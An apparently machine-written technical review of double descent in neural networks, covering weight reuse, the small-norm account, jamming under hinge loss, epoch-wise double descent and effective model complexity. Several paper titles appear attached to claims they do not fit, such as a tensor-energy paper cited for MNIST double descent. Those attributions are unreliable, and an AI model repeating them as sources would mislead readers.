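Small networks are hard to train to their lowest possible loss. SGD can reach quite different solutions depending on the starting weights, and a larger network sometimes ends with a higher training loss than a smaller one. Belkin and colleagues reduced this problem with a scheme they called weight reuse.

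Below the threshold, they trained the smallest network from random weights, then copied its trained hidden units into the next larger network and gave the added units small random weights with variance 0.01. They trained that network and repeated the process up to the threshold. In these runs, they cut the learning rate by 10% every 500 epochs and stopped when the network classified every training image correctly or after 6,000 epochs. Above the threshold, every network started from random weights, kept a fixed learning rate and trained for the full 6,000 epochs.

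The scheme makes the training loss fall smoothly with size, but it also makes the comparison uneven, because the starting weights, learning-rate schedule, stopping rule and accumulated training all change at the same point. A network just below the threshold starts from weights already trained in a series of smaller networks, while one just above it trains for at most 6,000 epochs. Belkin and colleagues placed the switch at the predicted threshold, so a drop in test loss caused by the switch would look just like the second descent.

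Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* by moving the switch. They used 4,200 MNIST images, for which the counting rule predicts a threshold of 42,000 parameters, or about 53 hidden units. *Analyzing the Double-descent Curve in Deep Learning* (Almeida, 2022), a master's thesis by a member of the group, gives the details. The test loss peaked at the switch whether it was placed at 21, 40 or 50 hidden units. A network with 21 units has 16,705 parameters, well under half the predicted threshold. In the run with the switch at 21 units, 16 networks came before the switch, so the last of them could have inherited up to 90,000 epochs of earlier training.

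Two further experiments support their suspicion. When the group reused weights at every size, test loss kept rising past the threshold, with no second descent. When Almeida started every network from random weights and trained it for 6,000 epochs, test loss fell steadily with size and then levelled off, without a peak. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) likewise found only the second descent on MNIST. Almeida concludes that the results neither prove nor disprove double descent but do expose a flaw in the original method.

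Belkin and colleagues also ran a control without weight reuse, starting every network from random weights. The results varied much more between runs, and the training loss no longer fell with every increase in network size. Belkin and colleagues still describe the double descent as clearly discernible. This conflicts with Almeida's result in a nearly identical setup, and the published details are not enough to explain the difference.

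Other experiments provide stronger evidence. Advani and Saxe averaged over 50 random seeds, did not reuse weights, and found peaks at both of their predicted thresholds. Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models also have a peak, and there were no starting weights to reuse because they solved for the output weights directly. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional imitation of the MNIST digits. They used squared loss, four seeds and between 10,000 and 200,000 epochs, and report double descent in test loss. By the counting rule, their threshold is about 800 hidden units.

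Differences in training length may explain much of this disagreement. In the linear model, the peak grows slowly with training time and is smaller when the data are cleaner, so 6,000 epochs on clean digits could easily be too few to show it. Advani and Saxe found a weak peak after 5,000 epochs of training on sevens and nines, but they trained their student networks on noisy data for at least 15 times as long. Weight reuse in effect trains the smaller networks for much longer, which would expose overtraining that does not appear in 6,000 epochs from a fresh start. If so, weight reuse exaggerates a real effect and also determines where the peak appears. The match between the peak and 40,000 parameters in Belkin and colleagues' main plot is therefore poor evidence for the counting rule.

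Sa-Couto and colleagues see the 6,000-epoch limit as a form of early stopping for the large networks, and take the failure of permanent reuse as support. But the inherited weights can also explain that failure. A large network that inherits the weights of an overtrained small one starts with most of the overtraining already present. If those weights already fit the training data, the gradient is close to zero and little will change them. Advani and Saxe's results for large networks all assume small initial weights, and in the linear model large initial weights never decay in directions without data. The experiment shows that a large network can keep a bad solution, but not how much it overtrains from a fresh start. Measuring that would require extending the runs above the threshold well past 6,000 epochs.

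### The small-norm explanation

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the size of the weights, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Their clearest case is a model with random Fourier features, a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random values. They found the output weights by least squares, choosing the solution with the smallest norm when many fitted the data equally well.

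With 10,000 MNIST images, test loss and the norm of the output weights both peaked at 10,000 features, then fell as the number of features grew. At the peak, the model classified no better than chance. A kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, predicted better than any finite model.

Past the threshold, the norm falls as features are added. After each addition, the previous smallest-norm fit still works if the new feature gets a weight of zero, so the smallest norm cannot go up. It usually goes down, because spreading the fit over one more feature allows smaller weights overall. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, so the model must use it whatever its norm.

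A smaller norm tends to give a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting ten points on a line with random ReLU features. With 40 features, the fitted curve swings widely between the points and has a norm of about 695, after scaling for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the scaled norm is about 159 and the curve is visibly smoother. Both curves pass through all ten points.

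They also proved a bound for noise-free data. If h\* is the true function, h is any function that fits all n training points, and the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, then with high probability the largest gap between h and h\* is less than

A e^(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) (‖h\*‖ + ‖h‖),

where A and B are constants and ‖·‖ is the norm associated with the kernel. The smallest-norm fit has a norm no larger than that of h\*, so it gets the best guarantee. The bound supports the direction of the argument and not much more. For digits, with d = 784 and n = 4,000, the term (n/log n)^(1/d) is about 1.01, and it is still about 1.01 with all 60,000 MNIST training images. The guarantee therefore barely improves with more data, and it does not cover noisy labels at all.

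When only the output layer trains, gradient descent from zero weights ends at the smallest-norm fit because the weights stay at zero throughout the frozen subspace. Advani and Saxe's eigenvalue account agrees with the norm account because the final weight along each learned direction is a value divided by that direction's eigenvalue, so the weights are largest where the eigenvalues are small.

Sa-Couto and colleagues tested whether the small norm causes the second descent. They fitted random ReLU features to 3,000 MNIST images and added a tiny penalty, of strength 10⁻⁸, that pulled the weights towards a chosen point instead of towards zero. Past the threshold, where many near-exact fits exist, this penalty selects the one closest to that point. With the point at zero, they got ordinary double descent. As they moved it further away, test loss past the threshold rose, and eventually the second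 descent disappeared. Moving the point did not change the number of parameters and barely changed the training loss, so extra parameters alone do not produce the second descent.

Belkin and colleagues conjecture that the small-norm account also holds for networks in which both layers train, but the total norm of the weights is a poor test of it. In Almeida's runs without weight reuse, the total norm rose steadily with width and had no peak, even as test loss fell. Each added unit adds its own starting weights, so the total can grow while the function becomes smoother.

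Khromov and Singh measured smoothness more directly, through the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a network's output per unit change in its input. Its exact value is impractical to compute, so they computed lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training example, and the upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. In convolutional networks trained on 100 classes of images, both bounds rose to the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as test loss did. They found similar curves in fully connected networks. They also derived an upper limit on the variance part of the test loss that grows with the Lipschitz constant. Without a matching lower limit, these results do not prove that the loss of smoothness causes the peak, but they are the best evidence here that the small-norm account applies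 to fully trained networks.

The account explains why test loss falls after the peak, but not how far it falls. Advani and Saxe's 16,326-unit student was far past the threshold at every noise level, yet it ended training with a higher test loss than the 60-unit student at an SNR of 1 and a lower test loss than every other size at an SNR of 10.

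## Deep fully connected networks trained with the hinge loss

Belkin and colleagues' clearest evidence for the small-norm account came from models whose hidden weights stay fixed during training. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, trained every layer of networks with five hidden layers and found a similar peak. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, then trained 20 networks at each size and proposed an explanation for both the peak and the second descent. Neither paper's experiments on these networks used an explicit penalty.

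### The hinge loss and the experiments

The networks had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with labels y = +1 and −1 and a single output f(x). For each training example, define the shortfall

Δ = 1 − y·f(x).

The quadratic hinge loss is ½Δ² when the shortfall Δ is positive and zero otherwise. If y = +1, an output of 0.3 gives a shortfall of 0.7 and a loss of 0.245, while any output of 1 or more gives no loss. An example with a positive shortfall is called "unsatisfied", even if its output has the correct sign.

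Under the hinge loss, an example classified correctly by a large enough margin contributes no gradient, so training stops once every example meets that margin. Squared loss penalizes an output of 1.5 as much as one of 0.5 when the target is 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches exactly zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. The physicists who ran these experiments chose the hinge loss because it gives training a definite end point. This choice did not seem to reduce accuracy. When Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) retrained a strong image classifier with the hinge loss in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, the test error was between 3.61% and 3.82%, compared with 3.72% with cross-entropy.

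For the digit experiments, they reduced each MNIST image to 10 numbers, its coordinates along the 10 directions in which the images vary most. With all 784 pixels as input, the threshold would fall at a width of only a few units, a difficulty Advani and Saxe also had with sevens and nines. With 10 inputs and five hidden layers of h units each, a network has 4h² + 16h + 1 parameters.

Spigler and colleagues trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images, at widths from 1 to 3,000, for 500,000 steps. The Geiger and colleagues (2019) runs used 10,000 images and lasted up to 2 million steps. Each step used the whole training set, so a step is an epoch, and even the shorter runs were about 80 times as long as the disputed 6,000-epoch MNIST runs with one hidden layer. (The main text of the first paper describes plain gradient descent, but its appendix lists Adam. The second paper explains that plain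 gradient descent was too slow.)

### Jamming

When grains repel each other only on contact, their stored energy is a sum of squared overlaps. At low density the grains can all fit without overlapping, so the energy is zero. Above a critical density they must overlap, the energy becomes positive and the packing turns solid. Physicists call this transition jamming.

The hinge loss has the same mathematical form. The weights correspond to the positions of the grains, each training example to a pair of grains, and the example's shortfall to the pair's overlap. Density corresponds to P/N, the number of examples per parameter. Below a critical network size N\*, training ends with some examples unsatisfied, and above N\* it can satisfy them all, so N\* is the interpolation threshold for this loss.

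Geiger and colleagues (2018) trained networks of about 8,000 parameters on random points with random labels and increased the number of points. When the ratio of points to parameters (P/N) passed 2.8 to 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter. On MNIST, it jumped to about 0.5 per parameter.

They explain the jump by bounding the number of unsatisfied examples from above and below. Close to the threshold, every unsatisfied example has a shortfall near zero, which amounts to one equation in the weights. N weights can generally satisfy at most N such equations, so there are at most N unsatisfied examples. The lower bound comes from the fact that training can only get stuck where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. The curvature of the network function bends the loss downwards in about half of all directions, and kinks in the ReLU function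 counteract this in roughly a quarter of all directions. The unsatisfied examples must counteract it in the rest, and each adds upward curvature in only one direction, so there must be at least N/4 of them. A network with more than 4P parameters should therefore never get stuck at a positive loss. The argument relies on curvature properties that the group measured in its networks but did not prove in general.

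The actual thresholds were far below 4P. For random labels, N\* was about 0.35P and hardly changed with depth (two, three or five hidden layers) or the number of inputs. On MNIST, the threshold was much smaller and grew more slowly than P. Spigler and colleagues saw the jump in a network of about 3,900 parameters while increasing the training set from 31,000 to 68,000 images, so the network could fit roughly eight or more images per parameter. Labels that follow a regular pattern take fewer parameters to fit than arbitrary labels. The threshold also depends somewhat on the optimizer and training time.

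### The cusp in test error

Spigler and colleagues plotted test error rather than test loss. As the networks grew, test error at the end of training first fell, then rose to a sharp peak, or cusp, at N\*, and then fell slowly. The cusp occurred at a different network size for each of the three training-set sizes, but the cusps lined up when each curve's network sizes were divided by its own N\*. Networks with two hidden layers behaved similarly.

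Within a single run, test error typically reached a minimum and then rose. The rise was large near N\* and slight in networks well below or above that size. When Spigler and colleagues plotted the lowest test error at any step instead of the final one, the cusp disappeared, so overtraining accounts for the whole cusp in these networks. They took the minimum from the test curve itself, which makes it slightly too low, but by far too little to hide a cusp.

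The hinge loss is partly responsible for the weak overtraining in large networks. Above N\*, a run ends when its loss reaches zero, which happens sooner in larger networks. With cross-entropy, training would continue to change the weights.

Advani and Saxe found a much weaker peak on clean digits. The longer runs here probably explain much of the difference. The reduction to 10 inputs may also matter, since losing information about the images acts much like label noise. With 10 inputs, test error in very large networks levelled off at about 5.4%, while averaged networks with 30 inputs reached about 2.1%.

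### Diverging outputs at the threshold

Geiger and colleagues (2019) attribute the cusp to the norm of the network function, the root-mean-square size of its outputs over the images. If a network can separate the training examples by a margin of at most 0.1 when its outputs have norm 1, the norm must grow to about 10 to reach the margin of 1 that the hinge loss requires.

Exactly at N\*, the largest margin available at a fixed norm is zero. If it grows in proportion to N − N\* just above the threshold, as it does in a network without hidden layers, then the norm that training must reach is

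‖f‖ ∝ 1/(N − N\*).

Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the outputs. The measured norms fit this relation well, although Geiger and colleagues chose the value of N\* that gave the straightest line. The divergence also became sharper with longer training, because the outputs take time to grow. Similarly, in the linear model, the peak in final loss keeps rising with longer training.

The argument is more complete for the norm than for test error. Scaling up every output leaves every classification unchanged, so large outputs cause wrong answers only if the function also becomes more erratic between the training points. Geiger and colleagues infer that the boundary between "odd" and "even" varies very strongly from run to run near N\*, and the measured variance of the outputs does peak there. Large outputs would raise the test loss more directly, because it also depends on their size.

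Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, conclude that early stopping, SGD noise or weight decay would each remove the divergence, so regularization should help most near N\*. Of these, the five-layer digit experiments tested only early stopping. The margin argument also implies that a penalty should move the threshold towards larger networks as well as lower the peak. If a penalty holds the norm down, a network can no longer make up for a tiny margin by growing its outputs, so it needs more parameters to satisfy every example.

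### Why larger networks keep improving

Two networks of the same size learn different functions when trained on the same images from different random initial weights. Geiger and colleagues (2019) attribute the slow second descent to these differences shrinking.

Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. At finite width h, the kernel's starting value depends on the random initial weights. Because the kernel is a sum over the units in the network, its relative fluctuations shrink as 1/√h, as is usual for sums of many random terms. The number of parameters N grows as h², so the fluctuations in the kernel, and therefore in the trained function, shrink as N^(−1/4).

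A fluctuation in the function slightly moves the boundary between the classes. Shifts in either direction are about equally likely, so their first-order effects on test error cancel, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the shift. The excess test error should therefore shrink as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the width roughly quadruples N, so it should halve the excess error.

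For the digit task, the fitted curve with its next correction term is

test error = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4).

That gives about 6.6% at 100,000 parameters, 5.9% at a million and 5.6% at ten million. When Geiger and colleagues let the exponents vary freely, the fits gave −0.28 instead of −1/4 for one quantity and −0.42 instead of −1/2 for another. They describe some of these fits as rather sloppy, so the data agree with the theory but don't determine the exponents precisely.

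### Averaging several networks

If random differences between runs cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of several networks should remove it. Geiger and colleagues (2019) averaged 20 networks at each size, and above N\* the test error became nearly flat. The remaining excess error fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of networks averaged, as the theory predicts. The averaged networks did slightly better a little above N\* than at much larger sizes. Right at N\*, the outputs vary too much for averaging to help reliably.

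In experiments by Geiger and colleagues (2020), networks with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 images showed the same double descent peak whether their initial outputs were small or large. Averaging removed it in both cases. Small initial outputs force the hidden units to change substantially during training, while large ones leave them almost unchanged, so the result does not depend on the network behaving like a model with a fixed hidden layer.

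For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the threshold was at 24 to 28 channels per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels classified between 67% and 72% of test images correctly, and averages of 20 of them reached about 80.6%. The widest single network reached a little under 77.5%. For a fixed computing budget, Geiger and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several networks somewhat wider than the threshold instead of training one very wide network.

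Averaging cancels the part of the overtraining error that varies from run to run, but each network still overtrains. Any error the networks share because they trained on the same sample also remains. Early stopping, by contrast, prevents the overtraining error from arising.

### Where the peak sits under different losses

Under squared loss, the interpolation threshold is near one parameter per number the network has to fit, or one per example if the network has a single output. The hinge loss requires each example to satisfy an inequality instead of an equation, and many examples do so without using up any of the network's degrees of freedom.

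*Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares squared loss with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, on linear classifiers whose test error can be calculated. With squared loss, the peak was always at one weight per example. With logistic loss, the threshold is the point at which some linear rule can classify every training example correctly. It was always below half a weight per example and depended on the data and the signal strength. Past that point, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, which is also the solution for hinge loss with a vanishing L2 penalty.

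| Model | Loss | Parameters per example at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, Kini and Thrampoulidis | squared | 1 |
| Linear classifier, Kini and Thrampoulidis | logistic | below 0.5 |
| Two-layer student, Advani and Saxe | squared | about 1 |
| Deep network on random labels, Geiger and colleagues (2018) | hinge | about 0.35 |
| Deep network on digits, Spigler and colleagues | hinge | about 0.06 to 0.13 |

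The table isolates the effect of the loss only in the linear case, because the deep networks and the two-layer students were trained on different data. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, found the same shift in networks with a fixed random hidden layer. The peak is at the point of linear separability for the logistic loss and at one feature per example for the squared loss. Their formula comes from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics, but it closely matched simulations.

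The evidence on the sharpness of the peak is less consistent. Kini and Thrampoulidis found that test error varied less with model size under logistic loss, although squared loss did better in some regimes when they chose the best model size for each loss. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) cites the same work as finding a sharper peak and almost no second descent under logistic loss, which is hard to reconcile with the original. In a model with random features, *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020) reports a lower peak for the hinge loss than for a loss based on absolute errors.

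The norm, by contrast, diverges faster under the hinge loss, as 1/(N − N\*). In linear regression with squared loss, the error formulas imply that it grows as |N − P|^(−1/2). The 2019 scaling paper gives a power of −2 for linear networks, which does not match those formulas. A faster-diverging norm need not produce a taller peak in test error, since classification depends only on the sign of the output.

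## Test loss plotted against both model size and training time

Most of the experiments so far compare networks of different sizes at one point in training, either the end of the run or the best epoch. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of increasing width and plotted each network's test error throughout training, with width on one axis and epochs on the other. At a fixed epoch, the plot shows model-wise double descent as width increases. At a fixed width, it shows how one network's test error changes during training, and in wide networks this curve shows epoch-wise double descent.

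### The size-by-epoch map

The best-known version of the map uses ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional image network with shortcut connections that skip layers. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the number of channels, k, in its first block, with 2k, 4k and 8k in the later blocks, up to the standard k = 64. They trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 15% of the labels wrong, and cropped and flipped the images at random (data augmentation). They used Adam without weight decay for up to 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on images with SGD for 500,000 steps, and Transformers on translation for 80,000 steps.

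A ridge of high test error runs across the map. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, observe that it exactly matches the contour along which the networks only just fit their training data. What a single network does over time depends on whether and when it reaches that contour:

| Network | Test error as training continues |
|---|---|
| Too small ever to fit the training data | falls throughout |
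| Barely able to fit it by the end of the run | falls, then rises |
| Large enough to fit it well before the end | falls, rises, then falls again |

Networks too small to fit the data therefore never show the second descent in time, however long they train. The textbook advice to stop early is right only for medium-sized networks.

Wider networks fit the training data in fewer epochs, so their test error peaks earlier. Overtraining begins before that peak, so in a wide network it starts and finishes early in a long run. In a network near the interpolation threshold, test error is still rising when the run ends. For the same reason, the model-wise peak moves with the length of training. If every run had stopped at epoch 500 instead of 4,000, the network with the highest test error would have been wider, because the networks that are just fitting the data at that point are wider.

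Label noise matters more for the peak over training time than for the peak over model size. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a model-wise peak in several settings without added noise, including image networks trained on CIFAR-100 (the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10) and Transformers trained on translation. They also looked for epoch-wise double descent in noise-free settings, but found it only in settings with 10% or more wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, ResNet18 showed it under Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, each with three learning-rate schedules, so the effect does not depend on one choice of optimizer.

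They believed they were the first to propose the effect, but Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, point to Baldi and Chauvin's earlier observations from 1991, in models that were not overparameterized.

### Effective model complexity

To describe both kinds of peak with one quantity, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

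EMC(T) = max { m : average training error of T on m random examples ≤ ε }.

The training procedure includes the network, the optimizer, the data augmentation and the number of epochs. Longer training and greater width raise the effective model complexity (EMC), and wrong labels lower it.

The hypothesis in "Deep Double Descent" compares the effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with near-zero error, with the number of training examples, P. If the EMC is well below or well above P, any change that raises it will lower the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the EMC may lower or raise the test error. On this view, a large network that trains for long enough passes through the same three regimes as a series of networks of increasing size, so epoch-wise and model-wise double descent are one phenomenon.

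The hypothesis fits the map well, but it is imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues call it informal because they have no principled way to choose ε and cannot yet say how wide the critical region around P is. They use ε = 0.1. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that has learned every correct label and none of the wrong ones has a training error of 0.1, so it counts as having fitted the data before it has begun to memorize noise. The hypothesis also allows test error to rise or fall in the critical region, so it is as compatible with a smooth curve there as with a peak.

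Nakkiran and colleagues do not think double descent requires label noise. They expect the same effect if a fixed rule changed some labels in a way that only looked random to the network, so they treat random wrong labels as a convenient way to make a task harder for a given type of network.

### Features that overtrain at different times

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* that epoch-wise double descent has a different cause. In their account, a network learns some features quickly and others slowly, and each feature has its own U-shaped curve of test loss over time. When the curves reach their lowest points at very different epochs, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

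They proved this for linear regression with many more examples than features. Suppose a feature has variance v across inputs and a true weight θ, and gradient descent with learning rate η starts from zero. For small steps, the feature contributes

s(1 − a)² + n·a², with a = 1 − e^(−λt),

to the test loss, where s = vθ² is the signal the feature carries, n = σ_ε²/P is the noise the network can absorb through it, and λ = ηv is its learning speed. The quantity a goes from 0 to 1 as the network fits the feature, and the two terms are again unlearned signal and fitted noise.

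Take a fast feature with s = 1, n = 1 and λ = 1, and a slow one with s = 3, n = 1 and λ = 0.001.

| Time t | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| 1,390 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

By t = 0.7 the network has learned half of the fast feature, which is the best it can do with that feature at this noise level. It then overtrains on the fast feature, and the total test loss climbs almost back to its starting value while the slow feature is still barely learned. As the network learns the slow feature, the total falls to 1.75, half the first minimum. The network then overtrains on that feature too, and the total ends at 2.00. Overtraining on each feature begins at t = ln(1 + s/n)/λ, the counterpart of the onset formula for the linear network.

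In this run, the total test loss doesn't drop below 3.50 again until about t = 93, more than 130 times as long as it took to reach the first minimum, so a run that ended at t = 50 would look like ordinary overtraining.

In Advani and Saxe's linear network the noise term was σ_ε²/λ, which is largest for the slowest directions, and no second descent occurred. The difference comes from the scale of the features in new inputs. In their model new inputs vary as much along a weak direction as along any other, so the large error in its weight counts fully in the test loss. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model the slow feature is small in new inputs too. Its weight still ends up with a large error, of variance σ_ε²/(Pv), but the test loss multiplies this by the feature's variance, v, so the v cancels. Every feature ends with the same noise term, σ_ε²/P, so a slow feature can be worth learning late.

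The slow feature must also have a large true weight, so that it carries substantial signal despite its small scale. Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with one feature that has standard deviation 1 and weight 1.5, and another that has standard deviation 0.15 and weight 10. Both carry the same signal, 2.25, but the network learns the first about 44 times faster.

This suggests giving each feature its own learning rate so that all the curves reach their minimum together. In the worked example, slowing the fast feature to λ = 0.0005 makes both curves reach their minimum at t ≈ 1,390, where the total loss is 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1.75. This removes the double descent and lowers the best loss. The total still rises to 2.00 afterwards, so the network still overtrains. Matching the learning speeds makes early stopping work properly, but early stopping is still needed.

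Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, solved a similar linear model with two groups of features, without restricting it to many more examples than features. They write the test error as

½(1 + Q − 2R),

where R measures how well the trained weights line up with the true ones and Q measures their size, with both scaled by the strength of the features. Fitting useful signal raises R, while fitting noise raises Q without helping R. When the network learned one group about 100,000 times faster than the other, the error rose and then stayed high, because the slow group played practically no part in the run. With smaller ratios the error fell a second time. Whether an experimenter sees a U or a double descent can thus depend only on how long the run is compared with the slowest useful feature.

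### Layers that learn at different speeds

The fast and slow features are less obvious in a neural network, but Heckel and Yilmaz associate them with the layers. They trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on data from a linear model, with noise-free targets and input features of steadily decreasing variance. When both layers had the same initial scale and learning rate (0.00008), the test loss showed double descent. Lowering the output layer's learning rate to 0.000001 removed the double descent and gave a lower test loss. This is a rare case of epoch-wise double descent in a small fully connected network with noise-free targets.

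Their theorem for this kind of network bounds the test error by a sum of U-shaped curves, whose timing depends on the initial scales and learning rates of the two layers. The experiments are better evidence, because the theorem requires a width that grows as the tenth power of the number of examples, far beyond any real network, and because an upper bound with two humps does not prove that the error itself has them.

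The same remedy worked in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final fully connected layer learned much faster than the convolutional layers. Giving that layer a smaller learning rate removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. Slowing learning in the later half of ResNet18's layers had a similar effect on the curve.

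Heckel and Yilmaz also measured bias and variance in the convolutional network during training. The variance kept rising with the number of epochs, whereas in model-wise double descent it peaks near the threshold and then falls. The EMC hypothesis treats epoch-wise and model-wise double descent as a single phenomenon, and this difference is evidence against that.

In a one-layer linear model, the speed at which a feature is learned depends only on the feature's variance. Olmin and Lindsten found that in a two-layer linear network it also depends on the feature's covariance with the target, and that it depends on this covariance alone if the two layers start with balanced weights. A feature with a small variance can therefore be learned quickly if it predicts the target well. Their exact solution covers only special starting weights, for which the features evolve independently of one another,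 so it shows what can determine the timing but does not predict it for an ordinary network.

### How much label noise it takes

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, studied how noisy the data must be for epochwise double descent to occur. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, at widths from k = 4 to k = 92 and with up to 10% wrong labels, and averaged the results over ten random seeds for each combination.

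| Wrong labels | Widths 4 and 32 | Widths 64 and 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | no double descent | no double descent |
| 2.5% to 5% | little or none | double descent, lowest error at the end |
| 10% | little or none | double descent, lowest error at the first minimum |

With 2.5% wrong labels, the bump was no larger than the random jitter in the test error, so the threshold is approximate. With 7.5%, the widest network still did best at the end of training. With clean labels, the test error never rose at any width, though the test loss could still have risen.

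Early stopping at the first minimum is therefore a mistake only at intermediate noise levels. Nakkiran and colleagues had concluded that it helps only networks near the interpolation threshold, but at 10% noise it helped Stephenson and Lee's widest networks. At the same noise level, some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks ended below their first minimum. The results may differ because Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets with Adam, while Stephenson and Lee used SGD.

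The two-feature example also has two noise thresholds when n changes for both features together. When n is below about 0.12, the network learns the slow feature quickly enough to offset the overtraining on the fast one, so the total has no first rise. Between about 0.12 and 2.4, the second minimum is lower than the first. Above 2.4 there are still two descents, but the network fits so much noise through the fast feature that the first minimum is lower. These thresholds depend on the invented signals and speeds, but the pattern needs only one noisy fast feature and one informative slow one.

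Stephenson and Lee's linear model reproduces the pattern in a different way. All its input features have the same variance, as in Advani and Saxe's network, but the noise affects only the directions in which the training data are plentiful. The network learns those directions early, overtrains on them, and then improves as it learns the noise-free directions. This assumption about the noise nearly guarantees double descent, and Stephenson and Lee leave open which kind of noise best represents wrong labels in a deep network. The model also predicts that the effect disappears in networks far above the threshold size, but they did not see it disappear in ResNet18 at any width they were able to train.

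To test whether slow but informative features cause double descent, they removed those features. The smallest principal components of the images, which mostly hold fine detail, should be the slowest to learn. When they kept only the 100 largest components, which account for 90% of the variance, the double descent disappeared. The network could still fit its training data, but its test error was higher, as expected if the missing components had been useful.

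Their other method replaces the final layer's weights, after a given number of epochs, with an approximate formula for the values they would reach if that layer trained forever on the current output of the earlier layers. This removed the double descent at every noise level from 0% to 40%, and it lowered the test error whenever there was noise. Both this method and Heckel and Yilmaz's, which slows the final layer, prevent the fast part from passing through its best point long before the slow part, although they seem like opposites. In the two-feature example, if the fast feature is fully fitted from the start, its contribution is constant at 1.00, and the total simply falls from 4.00 to 1.75 before the slow feature overtrains.

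Stephenson and Lee regard this procedure as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because the number of examples the network can fit passes the size of the training set without any peak in test error. Calling it a counterexample seems too strong, since the hypothesis allows test error to move either way in the critical region. Heckel and Yilmaz's linear model is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It has far fewer weights than examples and never comes close to fitting noisy data, so under the hypothesis longer training should only lower test error, yet its test loss rises and then falls again. The hypothesis covers only procedures based on neural networks, but the linear model shows that a second descent in time does not require interpolation.

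### Clean and wrong labels in fully connected networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three plain fully connected ReLU networks for much longer. They used CIFAR-10 images with 30% wrong labels, cross-entropy loss, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. They tracked the loss separately for training images with correct and with wrong labels.

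| Hidden layers | Parameters | Epochs | Test loss after its first fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 million | 1,000,000 | rises |
| 4 | 9.2 million | 1,000,000 | levels off |
| 6 | 14.4 million | 100,000 | rises, then falls from about epoch 7,000 |

All three networks learned the correctly labelled images first. The two larger networks made no progress on the wrong labels until about epoch 100, and the smallest until about epoch 300, when they began to memorize them. In the largest network, the test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 during this memorization, then fell even though the network continued to fit the wrong labels slightly better. In the smallest network, overtraining began at around epoch 300 and never reversed.

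By the end, all three networks fitted both kinds of label about equally well, so fitting the noise completely is not enough to produce a second descent. Kubo and colleagues match their networks to Nakkiran and colleagues' large, medium and small regimes, but the match is imperfect. In the 2019 map, the medium networks had a rising test error and no second descent, and the small ones could not fit the data at all. Here even the smallest network could fit the data, and it has about seven times the 500,000 parameters that the counting rule requires. The networks also differ in both depth and width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

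For each class, Kubo and colleagues then compared the average activity of every hidden layer on correctly labelled images with its average activity on mislabelled images of the same class. As the networks memorized the wrong labels, the two patterns grew apart, most of all in the later layers. This began at around epoch 1,000 in the two larger networks and epoch 30,000 in the smallest, where the separation stayed weaker. In the larger networks, correctly classified test images produced activity like that of the correctly labelled training images, and misclassified ones produced activity like that of the mislabelled images.

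They also found that a single unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network became far more active than the rest, starting at about the epoch when the test loss turned down. They propose that this unit helps to compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, letting the rest memorize wrong labels without affecting predictions on new images. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is only a correlation. The four-layer network separated the two kinds of image about as well and had no second descent, and both smaller networks also developed very active units shortly before their runs ended at a million epochs.

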